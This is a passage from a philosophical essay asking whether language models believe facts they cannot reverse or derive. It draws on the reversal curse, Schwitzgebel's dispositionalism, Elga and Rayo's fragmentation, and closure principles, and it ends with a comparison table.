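Other failures have no such excuse. Ellen has studied Spanish and sincerely says that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but she correctly treats words such as "anarquista" as masculine when they refer to a man. In a debate about grammar, it would be natural to say that she believes the rule, but someone predicting her mistakes in speech would say that she doesn't. Schwitzgebel argues that she is in between believing and not believing it, and that there is no "internal chalkboard" to check for the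 real answer. On his view, a full description of her dispositions includes everything there is to know about whether she believes the rule.

He contrasts this with a strong version of the view that beliefs are records, which he associates with Fodor and Eric Mandelbaum. It makes four claims:

- Believing something normally requires a representation with that content in the mind.
- The representation is normally either present or absent, with nothing in between.
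- Beliefs and desires cause rational action by interacting according to their contents.
- Particular stored representations, and not others closely related to them, produce a given action or inference.

The endless beliefs about zebras and beer are a problem for the first claim, and Ellen's case is a problem for the second. The strongest argument for records comes from the other two claims. People who say that there is beer in the fridge usually also go there when they want a beer. If one stored item produces both behaviours, that explains why they occur together. A dispositional account describes this pattern but does not explain why the dispositions occur together.

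A dispositionalist can reply that something in the brain must explain the pattern, but that it need not be an item that means "there is beer in the fridge". Many parts of the brain might contribute, and they might also support other beliefs. The disagreement is therefore partly about what researchers would find if they looked inside, which they can do with a language model.

Schwitzgebel's account is hard to apply to a language model because he developed it for human beings and gives conscious experience an important place in it. Researchers can measure what a model writes and the conclusions it draws, but they have no agreed way to tell whether it has experiences. Since no single disposition is necessary for belief, a lack of experience wouldn't automatically rule belief out, but a model without it would lack a large part of the stereotype.

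### A fact at rest in a network

When nobody is using a language model, it has weights but no activations. If it knows who Tom Cruise's mother is, that knowledge consists in what the weights would produce from a suitable prompt. Steiner describes a neural network's connection weights as a way of storing contents that the system isn't currently using.

During a forward pass, a model's activations can represent a fact. In the study of "Imagine" and Yoko Ono, researchers could sometimes read John Lennon's name from the activations in the early layers. Such activations are the closest thing in a network to an occurrent belief, and the weights correspond to dispositional belief. The comparison concerns only whether information is active, so it doesn't show that the model believes anything.

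Forward and reverse knowledge of the same fact can be written as two conditionals:

- **Forward:** if the prompt gives Tom Cruise and asks for his mother, the model answers "Mary Lee Pfeiffer".
- **Reverse:** if the prompt gives Mary Lee Pfeiffer and asks for her son, the model answers "Tom Cruise".

The conditionals have different triggers and different manifestations, so either can be true without the other. In the toy memory trained only on the forward sentence, W aᵢₙ = bₒᵤₜ, so the forward conditional is true, but W bᵢₙ = 0, so the reverse one is false. Salt similarly dissolves in water but not in cooking oil. The reversal curse seems stranger because people describe both dispositions as knowledge of a single fact.

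Each conditional can also hold to a greater or lesser degree, and the likelihood tests measure that degree. Schwitzgebel allows for this when he says that having a disposition is not always a yes-or-no matter.

His distinction between excused and unexcused failures also helps here. If GPT-4 refuses to discuss the children of a private individual, its refusal resembles Joe's denial that he has beer, and may be little evidence of what the model could otherwise produce. Berglund and colleagues' fine-tuned models failed differently. They gave the right names no more probability than random ones, so there was no sign that they were withholding an answer.

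The trigger also includes whether the model may write out intermediate steps, which the success of Balesni and colleagues' models depended on. A claim that a model knows something from its weights is therefore incomplete without the question and how the model may answer it.

### Record or basis

Dispositions usually have a basis, a physical structure that explains them. Salt dissolves because of its crystal structure, but the crystal contains no record that it is soluble. A network's weights are the basis of its dispositions to answer questions, but whether they are also a record of the facts depends on what counts as a record.

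The best reason to call them a record is that training leaves a trace of the fact, which the network then uses to produce the answer. In the toy memory, the trace is bₒᵤₜ aᵢₙᵀ. It works like an entry in the calculator's stored table, which Spitzer would count as explicit. The lookup reading of feed-forward blocks and the success of editing methods such as ROME suggest that real networks hold similar traces. Steiner quotes Zoltán Dienes and Josef Perner's definition, on which a system represents something explicitly if it has an internal state whose function is to indicate it. The trace arguably meets this definition, although Steiner thinks the definition is too loose, partly because it does not say whether overlapping states count.

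The best reason to call the weights only a basis is that they do not function as statements in the network's computation. The network multiplies activations by them, much as a calculator passes current through its circuits. The same weights can also store many facts at once, and a part of a matrix may have no meaning of its own. Fodor, whose requirement is stricter than Dienes and Perner's, held that a system represents something explicitly only if the form of an internal symbol encodes it, as the form of a sentence does. Overlapping traces in a matrix do not seem to have this kind of form.

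Two memories can learn different facts and end up with the same weight matrix. Suppose one memory has to return the vector (0, 1) for the cue (1, 0), and (−1, 0) for the cue (0, 1). If it stores each fact as the outer product of the output and the cue, adding the two products gives a matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Suppose a second memory works the same way but has to return (−0.8, 0.6) for the cue (0.6, 0.8), and (0.6, 0.8) for the cue (0.8, −0.6). Its products add up to the same matrix, so nobody could tell from the weights which pair of facts either memory had learned.

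The weights could still be a record, since the meaning of written words also depends on something outside them. The word "gift" means a present in English and poison in German, and the letters do not show which language the writer was using. Someone who thinks the weights are a record can say that the matrix and the vectors that the rest of the network uses for names together record the facts.

The toy memory's one-way recall is harder to explain away. A researcher can read its matrix backwards, from B to A, but the network cannot. Steiner distinguishes representations in a system from representations for the system. The trace of A's mother seems to be a record for the researcher in both directions, but for the network only from A to B.

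An explicit belief requires a record that the system uses as a record. The weights meet the first part of this requirement better than the second. Training leaves a trace of the fact in them, which researchers can sometimes change, but the network can use the trace only when it receives the right kind of cue. The vector for Mary Lee Pfeiffer that a forward pass produces is a better candidate, because later layers can use it to choose the next token. Whether or not the weights count as an explicit belief, when the model is not processing input, the fact is available to it only through what the weights would do with a cue, and in that sense the knowledge is dispositional.

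## Does a model that cannot reverse a fact believe it?

A person who believes that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" can normally answer both "What did Daphne Barrington direct?" and "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" A model fine-tuned only on sentences that put her name first can answer the first question but not the second. The model might never have believed the fact and only learned which words tend to follow her name.

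### The argument against belief

Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Anyone who believes that Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" has what they need to say who directed it, and will say so if they understand the question and are willing to answer.
2. The model understands the question, because it answers correctly when the prompt states the fact.
3. When the prompt doesn't state the fact, the model does no better than chance.
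4. So the model does not believe that Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". It has a one-way association that leads from her name to the description.

The models that Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned gave the right name no more probability than a random one, so unwillingness to answer does not explain the failure.

An equally simple argument leads to the opposite conclusion. *Are language models rational?* (2024) calls it the easiest way to argue that language models have beliefs. A model that can name the capital of France knows that Paris is the capital, and knowledge is a kind of belief, so the model also believes it. By the same reasoning, a model that can say what Barrington directed believes that she directed it. Here a right answer to one question is enough to show belief, while in the argument from reversal a wrong answer to another question is enough to rule it out. Both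 arguments assume that a model either believes a fact or doesn't, whatever the question.

### Having a thought and recalling a fact

Two well-known ideas in philosophy seem to support the claim that a believer can answer in both directions. One is the generality constraint, which Gareth Evans proposed in 1982. Roughly, anyone who can think that Tom is tall and that Ann is kind can also think that Tom is kind and that Ann is tall. Evans used it to constrain theories of human thought, but according to *Varieties of the generality constraint*, Carruthers and Camp have used it to decide whether a creature has conceptual thought. If beliefs are made of concepts, a creature that fails this test has no beliefs.

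In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn made a similar claim, which they called the systematicity of thought. They argued that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. By contrast, someone who learned a language from a phrase book could memorize how to say "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers can say both because they build sentences from parts they can rearrange, and Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that people build thoughts in the same way. They concluded that the mind cannot be a neural network in its general structure, since the links in such a network depend on how often things have occurred together, not on how a thought is put together.

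The reversal curse differs from what they had in mind, though it looks similar because the link from Barrington to her work depends on the order of words in the training text. "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" are different thoughts, and either can be true without the other, while a fact and its reverse describe the same situation. More importantly, both principles concern which thoughts someone can have. Someone who can think that the girl loves John may never have heard that she does, or may have heard and forgotten. Neither principle implies that a person who has stored a fact can recall it from any of its parts.

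Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves set a similar limit, saying that systematicity belongs to grammar and not to vocabulary, since a person can learn the word "cat" without learning "deciduous conifer". Remembering who directed what is more like learning vocabulary. Language learners often understand a foreign word on the page but can't produce it when they need it, and we don't take this as a sign that they can't think about what the word means.

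When the prompt states the fact, even small versions of GPT-3 can reverse it, so they can have thoughts that combine the name and the description in either order.

The generality constraint supports a better objection. Evans's constraint seems to require that a thinker use the same concept of Barrington in every thought about her. Wang and Sun attribute the reversal curse to the network representing a name it is reading separately from the same name when it is about to produce it, with nothing tying the two representations together. If so, one could argue that the model's stored knowledge contains no single concept of Barrington. But this objection depends on what is inside the network, which wrong answers alone cannot establish. Anyone who makes it must also explain how the same network connects the two representations when the fact is in its prompt.

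### Understanding a question without finding the answer

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) ask whether any English word ends in "mt". Most people understand the question and know how to spell "dreamt", yet many have trouble answering. On hearing the answer, they may well think, "I knew that already." The question is clear but still a poor cue, because people can easily get from a word to its last letters but have no quick way to get from the last letters to the word.

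In the test with the fact in the prompt, the question repeats the description from the sentence about Barrington, so the model can find the matching words and copy the name beside them. Its success shows that it understands the question, but not that the question is a good cue for facts in the weights. The premise about understanding is therefore true. The conclusion still doesn't follow, because the lack of a cue would also explain the wrong answer.

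The premise that the model does no better than chance holds only for open questions. When Lin and colleagues gave models four names to choose from, the models usually picked the right one if the name had come before the description in training. A defender of the argument can reply that the models probably looked up each name on the list, which requires only the association from name to description.

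But people seem to recognize "dreamt" in the same way, by starting from the word, spelling it, and seeing that it ends in "mt". If they can truthfully say on that basis that they already knew it, then a model that picks out Barrington by checking what she directed arguably already knew who directed "A Journey Through Time". So the reply explains the model's success but doesn't show that the model lacks the belief.

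### Backward recall in people

People also find it harder to recall a sequence backwards than forwards. In a 1995 study cited by Berglund and colleagues, Li and Lewandowsky found that changing the visual and spatial features of the study material affected backward recall but not forward recall. Some psychologists have concluded that the two directions depend on different mechanisms.

Saying a list backwards is a different task from reversing a fact about two things. A closer comparison is learning pairs of words and then recalling one when shown the other. The psychologists Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz argued in 1962 that such associations are symmetrical, and that one direction looks weaker mainly because one of the words is harder to bring to mind at all.

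A similar problem affects language models, which are more likely to produce names that training has required them to produce. But it doesn't account for the reversal curse. Even after training had required it to produce every name, Chaudhry and colleagues' model could not go from a description to the right name without thinking first. The models' association between names and descriptions seems to be one-way, which on Asch and Ebenholtz's view is not true of people.

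People also rarely fail in the reverse direction as completely as the models do. This may be partly because a person who hears a fact can think it over in both directions while it is still in mind, a step that next-token training does not include. A model can do something similar when the fact is in its prompt.

Other animals may be closer to the models. Berglund and colleagues mention research suggesting that primates often fail to reverse what they have learned when the order in time changes. A monkey might learn that a sound comes before a picture, but not connect the two when the picture comes first. If one-way learning rules out belief, then that monkey has no belief about the sound and the picture either. Some people will accept this, but anyone who thinks the monkey does have such a belief needs a different argument against belief in models.

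### Belief relative to a question

A person who clearly has beliefs can also recall a fact in only one direction. Elga and Rayo imagine a man named Jack, who occasionally sees a neighbour named Beatrice Ogden. If someone asks how he knows her, he says at once that she lives in apartment 23-H, but if someone asks who lives in 23-H, he tries to remember and can't.

They then imagine giving Jack two sentences to complete. One gives the name Beatrice Ogden and leaves her apartment number blank, and the other gives 23-H and leaves the resident's name blank. If Jack believes that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, and belief is enough for answering, he should be able to complete both. If he doesn't believe it, he should be able to complete neither. He can complete only one, so neither description predicts what he does.

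Few people would say that Jack only associates Beatrice Ogden with 23-H and has no belief about where she lives. But according to the argument against belief in models, this is how a model gets its right answers, by association and without belief.

Elga and Rayo's solution is to describe what information a person can use in each kind of situation. They draw a comparison with a telephone directory, which is easy to search by name and hard to search by number. Fragmentation is the view that a mind has several belief states, which guide it in different situations. Robert Stalnaker used the idea in 1984 to explain how people can fail to see the consequences of their beliefs.

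They write a person's state of mind as an access table, which lists situations beside the information that the person can use immediately in each. This is an access table for GPT-4 in 2023:

| Situation | Information GPT-4 could use |
|---|---|
| A user asks who Tom Cruise's mother is | Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer |
| A user asks who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is | Nothing relevant |
| A user states that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother, then asks who her son is | Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer |
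| A user asks which of four actors is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son | Probably that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer |

The last row is a prediction based on Lin and colleagues' results with invented celebrities. Three of the four rows contain the same information. Elga and Rayo favour an approach that defines a piece of information by the possible worlds it rules out. Any world where Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother is also one where Cruise is her child, so the information has no direction, although the model's access to it does. This means we don't have to choose between a belief and a "directed association", although the argument against belief assumes we do.

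A table can also distinguish cases that everyday descriptions treat as the same. Suppose one model learned about Cruise and Pfeiffer only from sentences that name him first, and another only from sentences that name her first. It is true in a way that each model half believes the fact, but saying so would not tell a user which questions each can answer. Elga and Rayo make this point with two witnesses who are both confused about whether a criminal had a beard. One picks bearded men from line-ups but describes a beardless man to a sketch artist, and the other does the reverse.

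Someone might reply that Jack has no belief about 23-H until a question reminds him of it. Elga and Rayo ask what about Jack beforehand makes the answer come so easily. If he has a memory that becomes a belief when he recalls it, a full account still has to specify which memories he can recall in which situations, as the table does. The reply may suit language models better than people, since the weights would hold something like memories and a model would form beliefs only during a forward pass. Even so, the model would form a belief about Cruise's mother when asked the forward question but not when asked the reverse one.

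The main weakness of this approach is that it doesn't specify how many rows to use. A table with a separate row for every wording of every question would fit any model perfectly but would only list what the model does. Elga and Rayo recommend enough rows to cover most of what someone is disposed to do, but few enough to give a reasonably systematic description. They don't try to match the rows to parts of the mind.

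The reversal curse is easy to describe in a table of when a model can use a fact, because two rows cover every fact in Berglund and colleagues' main experiment. The model can use a fact if the question supplies the part that came first in training, and otherwise it can't. Other failures need more rows. Slocum and colleagues' model relied on a false law of gravity in one task and rejected it in another, so its table would need a row for each kind of task. The table could record that difference once it was observed but could not have predicted it.

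Fragmentation also doesn't excuse every gap. Under Rayo and Elga's theory of fragmented decision-making in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, rational people must often go through trains of thought that make their states of mind more unified. A model that can name Cruise's mother but not Pfeiffer's son would then be less rational than it should be, which is different from lacking a belief. Connecting the two directions is hard for a model that has learned the fact in only one order, because it has to guess names and check them.

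Finally, a table doesn't settle whether GPT-4 believes that Pfeiffer is Cruise's mother. Elga and Rayo suggest saying that someone believes something when their table predicts enough of the dispositions that people associate with believing it. They find a looser rule tempting but don't accept it: anything that can be used in at least one situation counts as a belief. For language models, that rule would be very generous, since it would count a fact that a model produces only in response to one exact phrase.

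### Three verdicts

That suggestion is close to Schwitzgebel's dispositionalist view. Representationalists, who think beliefs are internal records, and people who deny that language models have beliefs would judge the same evidence differently.

A dispositionalist would count GPT-4's failure to name Pfeiffer's son as evidence against its believing that she is Tom Cruise's mother, but only as one missing disposition among many. The model could name Cruise's mother in response to many wordings of the question, and it could presumably correct someone who named a different woman and draw conclusions that start from Cruise. For most purposes we could naturally say that it believed she was his mother, though this would mislead someone who wanted to learn about Pfeiffer. The case for belief is weaker with an invented celebrity, because a model whose training data included only thirty wordings of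 one sentence about that person may have few relevant dispositions beyond repeating the description.

How much is missing also depends on the kind of dispositionalism. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) calls a view narrow if it counts only dispositions to behave and to enter other mental states, and wide if it also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences. The reversal curse matters more on a narrow view, because on a wide view the missing answer matters much less than whether the model has any experiences.

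*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) quotes a simpler behavioural test from Schwitzgebel: a model believes P if it consistently produces P, or text with similar content, when asked directly about P. It isn't obvious what counts as asking directly. "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" seems to be a direct question about the fact that Barrington directed it, and if it is, the fine-tuned model fails the test. If the question must be "Did Barrington direct 'A Journey Through Time'?", the model may pass, since this question supplies her name.

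Representationalists ask whether the model has a record of the fact. If a trace in the weights is enough, the model has a record, and the reversal curse shows only that it can't retrieve that record in both directions. If a belief must be built from reusable symbols, as Fodor held, the trace may not qualify, but it would fail for the same reason in a model that answered in both directions. So the reverse question is not a very good test on this view, and it is more useful to study how the network stores the fact, including whether models that learn both orders keep one record or two.

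*AI Wellbeing* finds that almost all the theories it considers allow beliefs in language agents, programs that combine a language model with a written memory and plans. When an agent reads a note it has written in its memory, such as "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the fact is in its prompt, so the agent can reverse it. Even a strict representationalist can then point to a sentence with the right parts. Whether a model believes a fact in this sense may therefore depend on where it stores the fact.

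Others deny that language models believe anything. Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything because, at a fundamental level, it only predicts sequences. The reversal curse seems to support him, since next-token training would lead one to expect it. But Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, object that this argument infers how a system works from what it is for. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet they came to track the truth in many areas because this helped them do so. Predicting text might likewise lead a model to keep track of what is true.

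The reversal curse doesn't answer this objection. It shows that a model trained to predict text fails to learn the reverse of a fact when learning it would not have improved its predictions on that text. Such a model could still track the truth wherever doing so improves its predictions. And someone who thinks that sequence prediction rules out belief would also deny beliefs to a model that could reverse every fact, so their view doesn't depend on the reversal curse.

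### Standards for belief in language models

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether a representation inside a model works like a belief:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on matters where the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** it follows logic and probability closely enough, and stays the same when a sentence changes its wording but not its meaning.
- **Uniformity:** it works the same way across subjects, so that a method for reading it from sentences about cities also works for sentences about numbers.
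- **Use:** the model relies on it in deciding what to write.

Each standard is a matter of degree, and the more fully a representation meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside the network because they thought a model's behaviour gave too little evidence. For example, economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but this doesn't work on a language model because it can't receive the money.

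Their coherence standard seems to apply directly to reversal. They say that "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same degree of belief, because they describe the same state of affairs. Berglund and colleagues had suggested testing the reversal curse on a similar pair, a cup on a table and a table under a cup.

However, a model could meet this standard and still suffer from the reversal curse. Researchers usually test coherence by giving the model complete sentences and training a probe to read from its activations whether it treats them as true. By the end of "'A Journey Through Time' was directed by Daphne Barrington", the model has processed her name, so it could recall what she directed, match it to the title, and treat the sentence as true, just as it does with "Daphne Barrington directed 'A Journey Through Time'". The probe would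 then detect a coherent belief even if the model couldn't answer "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?". To cover reversal, the standard would also have to test whether the model can supply the name or title when it is missing.

Probes can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier tested probes that were more than 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences. A poor result on coherence may therefore reflect the method more than the model, much as a wrong answer to a reverse question may reflect the cue more than what the model believes.

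In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked whether a single number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, can predict how a model answers many different questions about the same unknown. The unknowns were whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. They gave the model 16 prompts for each of 500 cases of each kind. In some prompts they asked for a probability, and in others they asked for a decision or offered a hypothetical bet.

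They then inferred the number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the strongest models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Less capable models were much harder to predict. So the hypothetical bets that strong models say they would take mostly agree with the probabilities they state.

For a yes-or-no decision, the formula that connects the number to the answers is

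logit P(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z)

where z is the degree of belief, aⱼ is the answer to prompt j, logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)), and αⱼ and βⱼ are numbers estimated for each prompt. Suppose αⱼ is 0 and βⱼ is 2. A degree of belief of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, so the odds that the model says yes are 16 to 1, or about 94%. If βⱼ is 0, the degree of belief makes no difference to the answer.

One could extend this test to stored facts by counting a correct answer as a yes. The forward question about Barrington would have a large β and the open reverse question a β near zero. A single number could then fit all the model's answers, but only because the formula allows some questions to have nothing to do with the belief. To find out whether the model believes the fact as a person would, researchers would also have to report how many ordinary questions about the fact have a β near zero.

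Smolin and Wilder's prompts don't raise this problem, because each one includes the details of the case, such as the patient's data or the transcript of the game. The beliefs they measure are therefore largely ones that a model forms from its prompt. They also ask whether a belief belongs to the base model or to one instance of it, meaning the model together with the text of a particular conversation. To compare instances, they let a model reason and then questioned several copies that continued from the same point. The models' beliefs changed considerably during the reasoning, so an instance can believe something that the base model does not.

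When a prompt says that Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" and the model then correctly answers who directed it, there is good reason to think that instance of the model believes she did. Its success also shows that the base model understands the question, because every instance has the same weights. It doesn't show what the base model believes about Barrington, since the information came from the prompt.

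## Do facts that could be derived but have not been count as believed?

Llama 3 learned from fine-tuning that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. It follows that Russ's spouse was born in Showing, but the model could not output this conclusion until it had written "Hay". Whether it already believed the conclusion depends on which consequences of a belief count as beliefs too. On the broadest view, people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, and on the narrowest, they believe only what their minds have recorded. Philosophers have also proposed that people believe what they could easily work out, what they would agree to if asked, or what already guides their actions.

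### Everything that follows

Closure is the principle that whoever believes some things also believes what follows from them. Logicians often state it for knowledge. In *Contextual Epistemic Logic* (2009) it has the form

(Kφ ∧ K(φ → ψ)) → Kψ

where Kφ means that a person knows φ. Someone who knows that it is raining, and knows that the match is off if it is raining, also knows that the match is off. The principle matters to philosophers partly because both sides in a famous argument about scepticism rely on it. The sceptic says that you can't know you aren't a brain in a vat, receiving false experiences from a computer, and concludes that you don't know you have hands. Followers of G. E. Moore argue in the opposite direction, from knowing that you have hands to knowing that you aren't such a brain. Even philosophers who think that the standards for knowledge vary with context accept closure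 within one context, though not from one context to another.

Robert Stalnaker's definition of belief, quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, gives one reason to accept closure, the view that anyone who believes some facts also believes what follows from them. On this definition, people believe P if they are inclined to do what would usually get them what they want, supposing that P and the rest of their beliefs are true. In every world where Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in Showing, Russ's spouse was born in Showing. Someone whose actions suit the first two facts therefore needs no further disposition to believe the third. By the same reasoning, a fact and its reverse are a single belief.

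No finite system behaves as if it believed everything that follows from the facts it stores. Suppose a network stores 20 relations, such as "teacher" and "spouse", for each of 1,000 people, and each relation links that person to another of the 1,000. These 20,000 facts imply 400,000 two-hop facts and 160 million four-hop facts, and longer chains imply even more.

The philosopher Christopher Cherniak calculated in *Minimal Rationality* (1986) how long it would take to check whether someone's beliefs are consistent by using a truth table, which has a line for every combination of true and false. For 138 independent beliefs, the table has 2¹³⁸ lines, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Even a computer that checked each line in the time light takes to cross a proton would need longer than the age of the universe. Truth tables are slow, but *Are language models rational?* notes that checking consistency is NP-complete,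 which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

Cherniak argued that believers must draw some of the useful conclusions that follow from their beliefs, but need not draw all of them. Someone who never drew any conclusions from a supposed belief would hardly count as having it. On this view, a model's failure on one two-hop question doesn't show that it lacks the two beliefs needed to answer it.

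Closure could instead be a rule about what people ought to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) attributes to Zangwill the view that people who believe P, and believe that P implies Q, should believe Q. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, claim that these two beliefs typically cause a belief in Q.

In *Logic and Reasoning*, Harman (1984) objects to the rule that people ought to believe whatever follows from their beliefs. When a conclusion is absurd, it may be better to give up a premise. Most other conclusions are too trivial to be worth the limited room in a person's mind.

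### Closure in work on language models

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the strictest definition in this literature. A model "believes⁺" p if it is confident of p, believes everything that follows from p, and believes nothing that implies that p is false. The definition is based on the philosopher Crispin Sartwell's view that no belief stands in isolation. In the paper's example, Llama 3 8B said that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model does not believe⁺ that they are, and many people would fail to meet the definition for the same reason.

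In Fierro and colleagues' definition, the second condition covers only what follows from p alone. The reverse of a fact follows from that fact alone, so a model with the reversal curse fails the condition. The birthplace of Russ's spouse follows only from two facts together, so a model could meet the condition for each fact and still be unable to answer the two-hop question. In the platypus test, however, Fierro and colleagues combined two of the model's answers into a single belief. If believing two facts separately means believing them jointly, the model must also believe the two-hop conclusion.

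Fierro and colleagues also describe a weaker standard, based on the work of J. L. Austin, that limits closure to relevant consequences and requires the model to get them right only most of the time. By this standard, Llama 3 does know that platypuses are mammals. But they leave open whether a consequence must be relevant to the fact itself or to some task. If relevance depends on the task, the model that learned about Daphne Barrington might know what she directed when the task is writing her biography, but not when it is compiling film credits.

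*Are language models rational?* sets a lower standard of coherence for models trained to be truthful. They should not believe both p and its negation, but the paper doesn't require them to believe what follows from p. A model that lacks the conclusion about Russ's spouse meets this standard as long as its beliefs don't contradict each other. Smolin and Wilder test whether a model's answers to many questions about one unknown agree, and a model could do well on that test without drawing further consequences.

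Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, comes closer to the view that a system believes whatever follows from its beliefs. He says that a system that believes p arguably has a dispositional belief in "p or q" for every q, so a complete list of its beliefs would be infinite. He proposes a "thought log", a running list of an AI system's beliefs and goals, so he suggests limiting it to active judgments, the most significant attitudes, or attitudes that match a search.

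Chalmers's example needs only one fact and one simple rule, so it does not imply that a system believes whatever follows from several separately stored facts. He also notes that model edits, such as one that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, work in only one direction, and he takes this as a sign that the method does not reveal a robust representation of the edited fact.

### A record, or a short step from one

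If people believe only what their minds have recorded, they need not believe the endless consequences of their beliefs. A record can also be a cause, and Harman, in *Is There Mental Representation?*, describes an explicit belief as a real state of a person that can lead to other beliefs or to action. But this view implies that hardly anyone believes that wild zebras don't wear overcoats until the question comes up. Someone who accepts Audi's distinction can reply that, until then, people were only disposed to believe it.

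On this view, how much a system believes depends on the form of its records. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts sentences with maps. Someone can change a sentence that gives the distance from a mountain to a river without changing any other sentence, but moving the mountain on a map changes its distance from everything else on the map. A map therefore records many facts that nobody has worked out.

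Language models sometimes behave as if they stored facts as a list of sentences, and sometimes as if they stored them on a map. Editing one fact often doesn't change what the model says about its consequences. But when GPT-3.5 learned the distances from "City 50337" to other cities, it could often say that the city was Paris and what people eat there.

Harman's account of implicit belief lies between closure and the view that only recorded facts count as beliefs. Almost everyone believes that 104 + 3 = 107, although few people have a record of that sum. They believe it implicitly because their explicit beliefs obviously imply it and they can reach it without any real thought. *Change in view* (2008) treats implicit belief as a matter of degree that depends on how easily and automatically a person can infer something from explicit beliefs. William Lycan explored accounts of this kind in "Tacit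 Belief".

This account would become closure again if people also believed whatever followed easily from their implicit beliefs. A person would then believe the conclusion of any chain of easy steps, however long. Harman avoids this by requiring implicit beliefs to follow easily from explicit ones. A conclusion four steps away from a person's explicit beliefs may be too far, even if each step is easy.

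How hard an inference is also depends on memory. Cherniak imagines a man named Smith, who believes that an open flame can ignite gasoline and that his match has an open flame. Yet he holds the match to a gasoline tank to see whether the tank is empty. The inference is simple, but Smith misses it because he doesn't bring the two beliefs to mind together.

In "Tacitness and Virtual Beliefs" (1992), Mark Crimmins proposed a test that doesn't involve derivation. A person has a virtual belief if their dispositions are, in the relevant respects, as if they had an explicit one. For example, someone who has never thought about whether zebras wear overcoats behaves much like someone who has memorized that they don't.

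Harman and Crimmins had people in mind, but researchers could apply this test to a language model by training a copy of it on the conclusion and comparing the copy with the original. Lampinen and colleagues did something close to this when they added written inferences to a model's training data. The additions greatly improved the model's reversals, so before the extra training it did not behave as if it had a record of the reversed facts. The comparison requires deciding which differences are relevant, because training on any sentence makes its words more probable.

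### Agreeing and acting

A simple way to find out what someone believes is to ask. *Are language models rational?* turns this into a measure of how strongly a model believes p:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

The model receives the question "Is it the case that p?" The total probability of answers that agree, such as "yes" and "yeah", is as(p), and the total for answers that disagree is ds(p). If as(p) is 0.6 and ds(p) is 0.2, with the remaining 0.2 on evasive answers, the model's strength of belief is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75.

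This measure would probably credit a model with some facts that it can't produce in reverse. A yes-or-no question about whether Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time" has to mention her, and her name is the cue the model needs. The format should help less with "Is it the case that Russ's spouse was born in Showing?" The model still has to join two facts if it starts from Russ, and would have to reverse one if it starts from Showing. Researchers would also need to ask about wrong names and cities, in case the model tends to say yes. Fierro and colleagues include this comparison in their definition, which requires high confidence in p relative to the alternatives.

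Agreement can also mislead because an opinionated person may form a view on hearing a question and state it as if they had always held it. The paper acknowledges that its measure doesn't work for a model that can lie, because it treats whatever the model answers as what the model believes.

Conduct is another test of belief. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes beliefs as guiding action and as things people take for granted when they reason about something else. But what people do can conflict with what they say. In one case from *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Ben knows that a bridge is closed but still drives towards it. Intellectualists say that he believes what he says and consciously judges. Others give more weight to what he does, and *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* treats such people as in between believing and not believing.

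The two tests overlap for a language model because, as Chalmers notes, its main form of action is producing text. They can still give different results, so a test of conduct needs a task that doesn't ask about the belief, like the smart-oven code in the study by Slocum and colleagues. For the two-hop case, a researcher could ask a model to write a birthday card to Russ's spouse that mentions the city where she was born. If the card begins "Dear Hay", the model has written the bridge entity and may go on to name the right city, Showing. If it begins "Happy birthday!", the model may name the wrong city. Whether the conclusion guides the model's conduct could therefore depend on how the card begins.

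### Six cases

The table applies each answer to a language model. Some entries are predictions from the experiments, not direct results.

| Case | Everything that follows | Only what has a record | What follows easily | What it would agree to | What guides its conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact asked as trained: what did Barrington direct? | Yes | Yes, if a trace in the weights is a record | Yes, with nothing to derive | Yes | Yes, when her name comes up |
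| Same fact reversed: who directed "A Journey Through Time"? | Yes | Only if the record has no direction | No | Probably, if the question includes her name | Only when her name comes up |
| Two-hop answer given at once: who created Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Two-hop answer given only after written steps: where was Russ's spouse born? | Yes | No | Only if writing counts as easy | Only after writing | Only after writing "Hay" |
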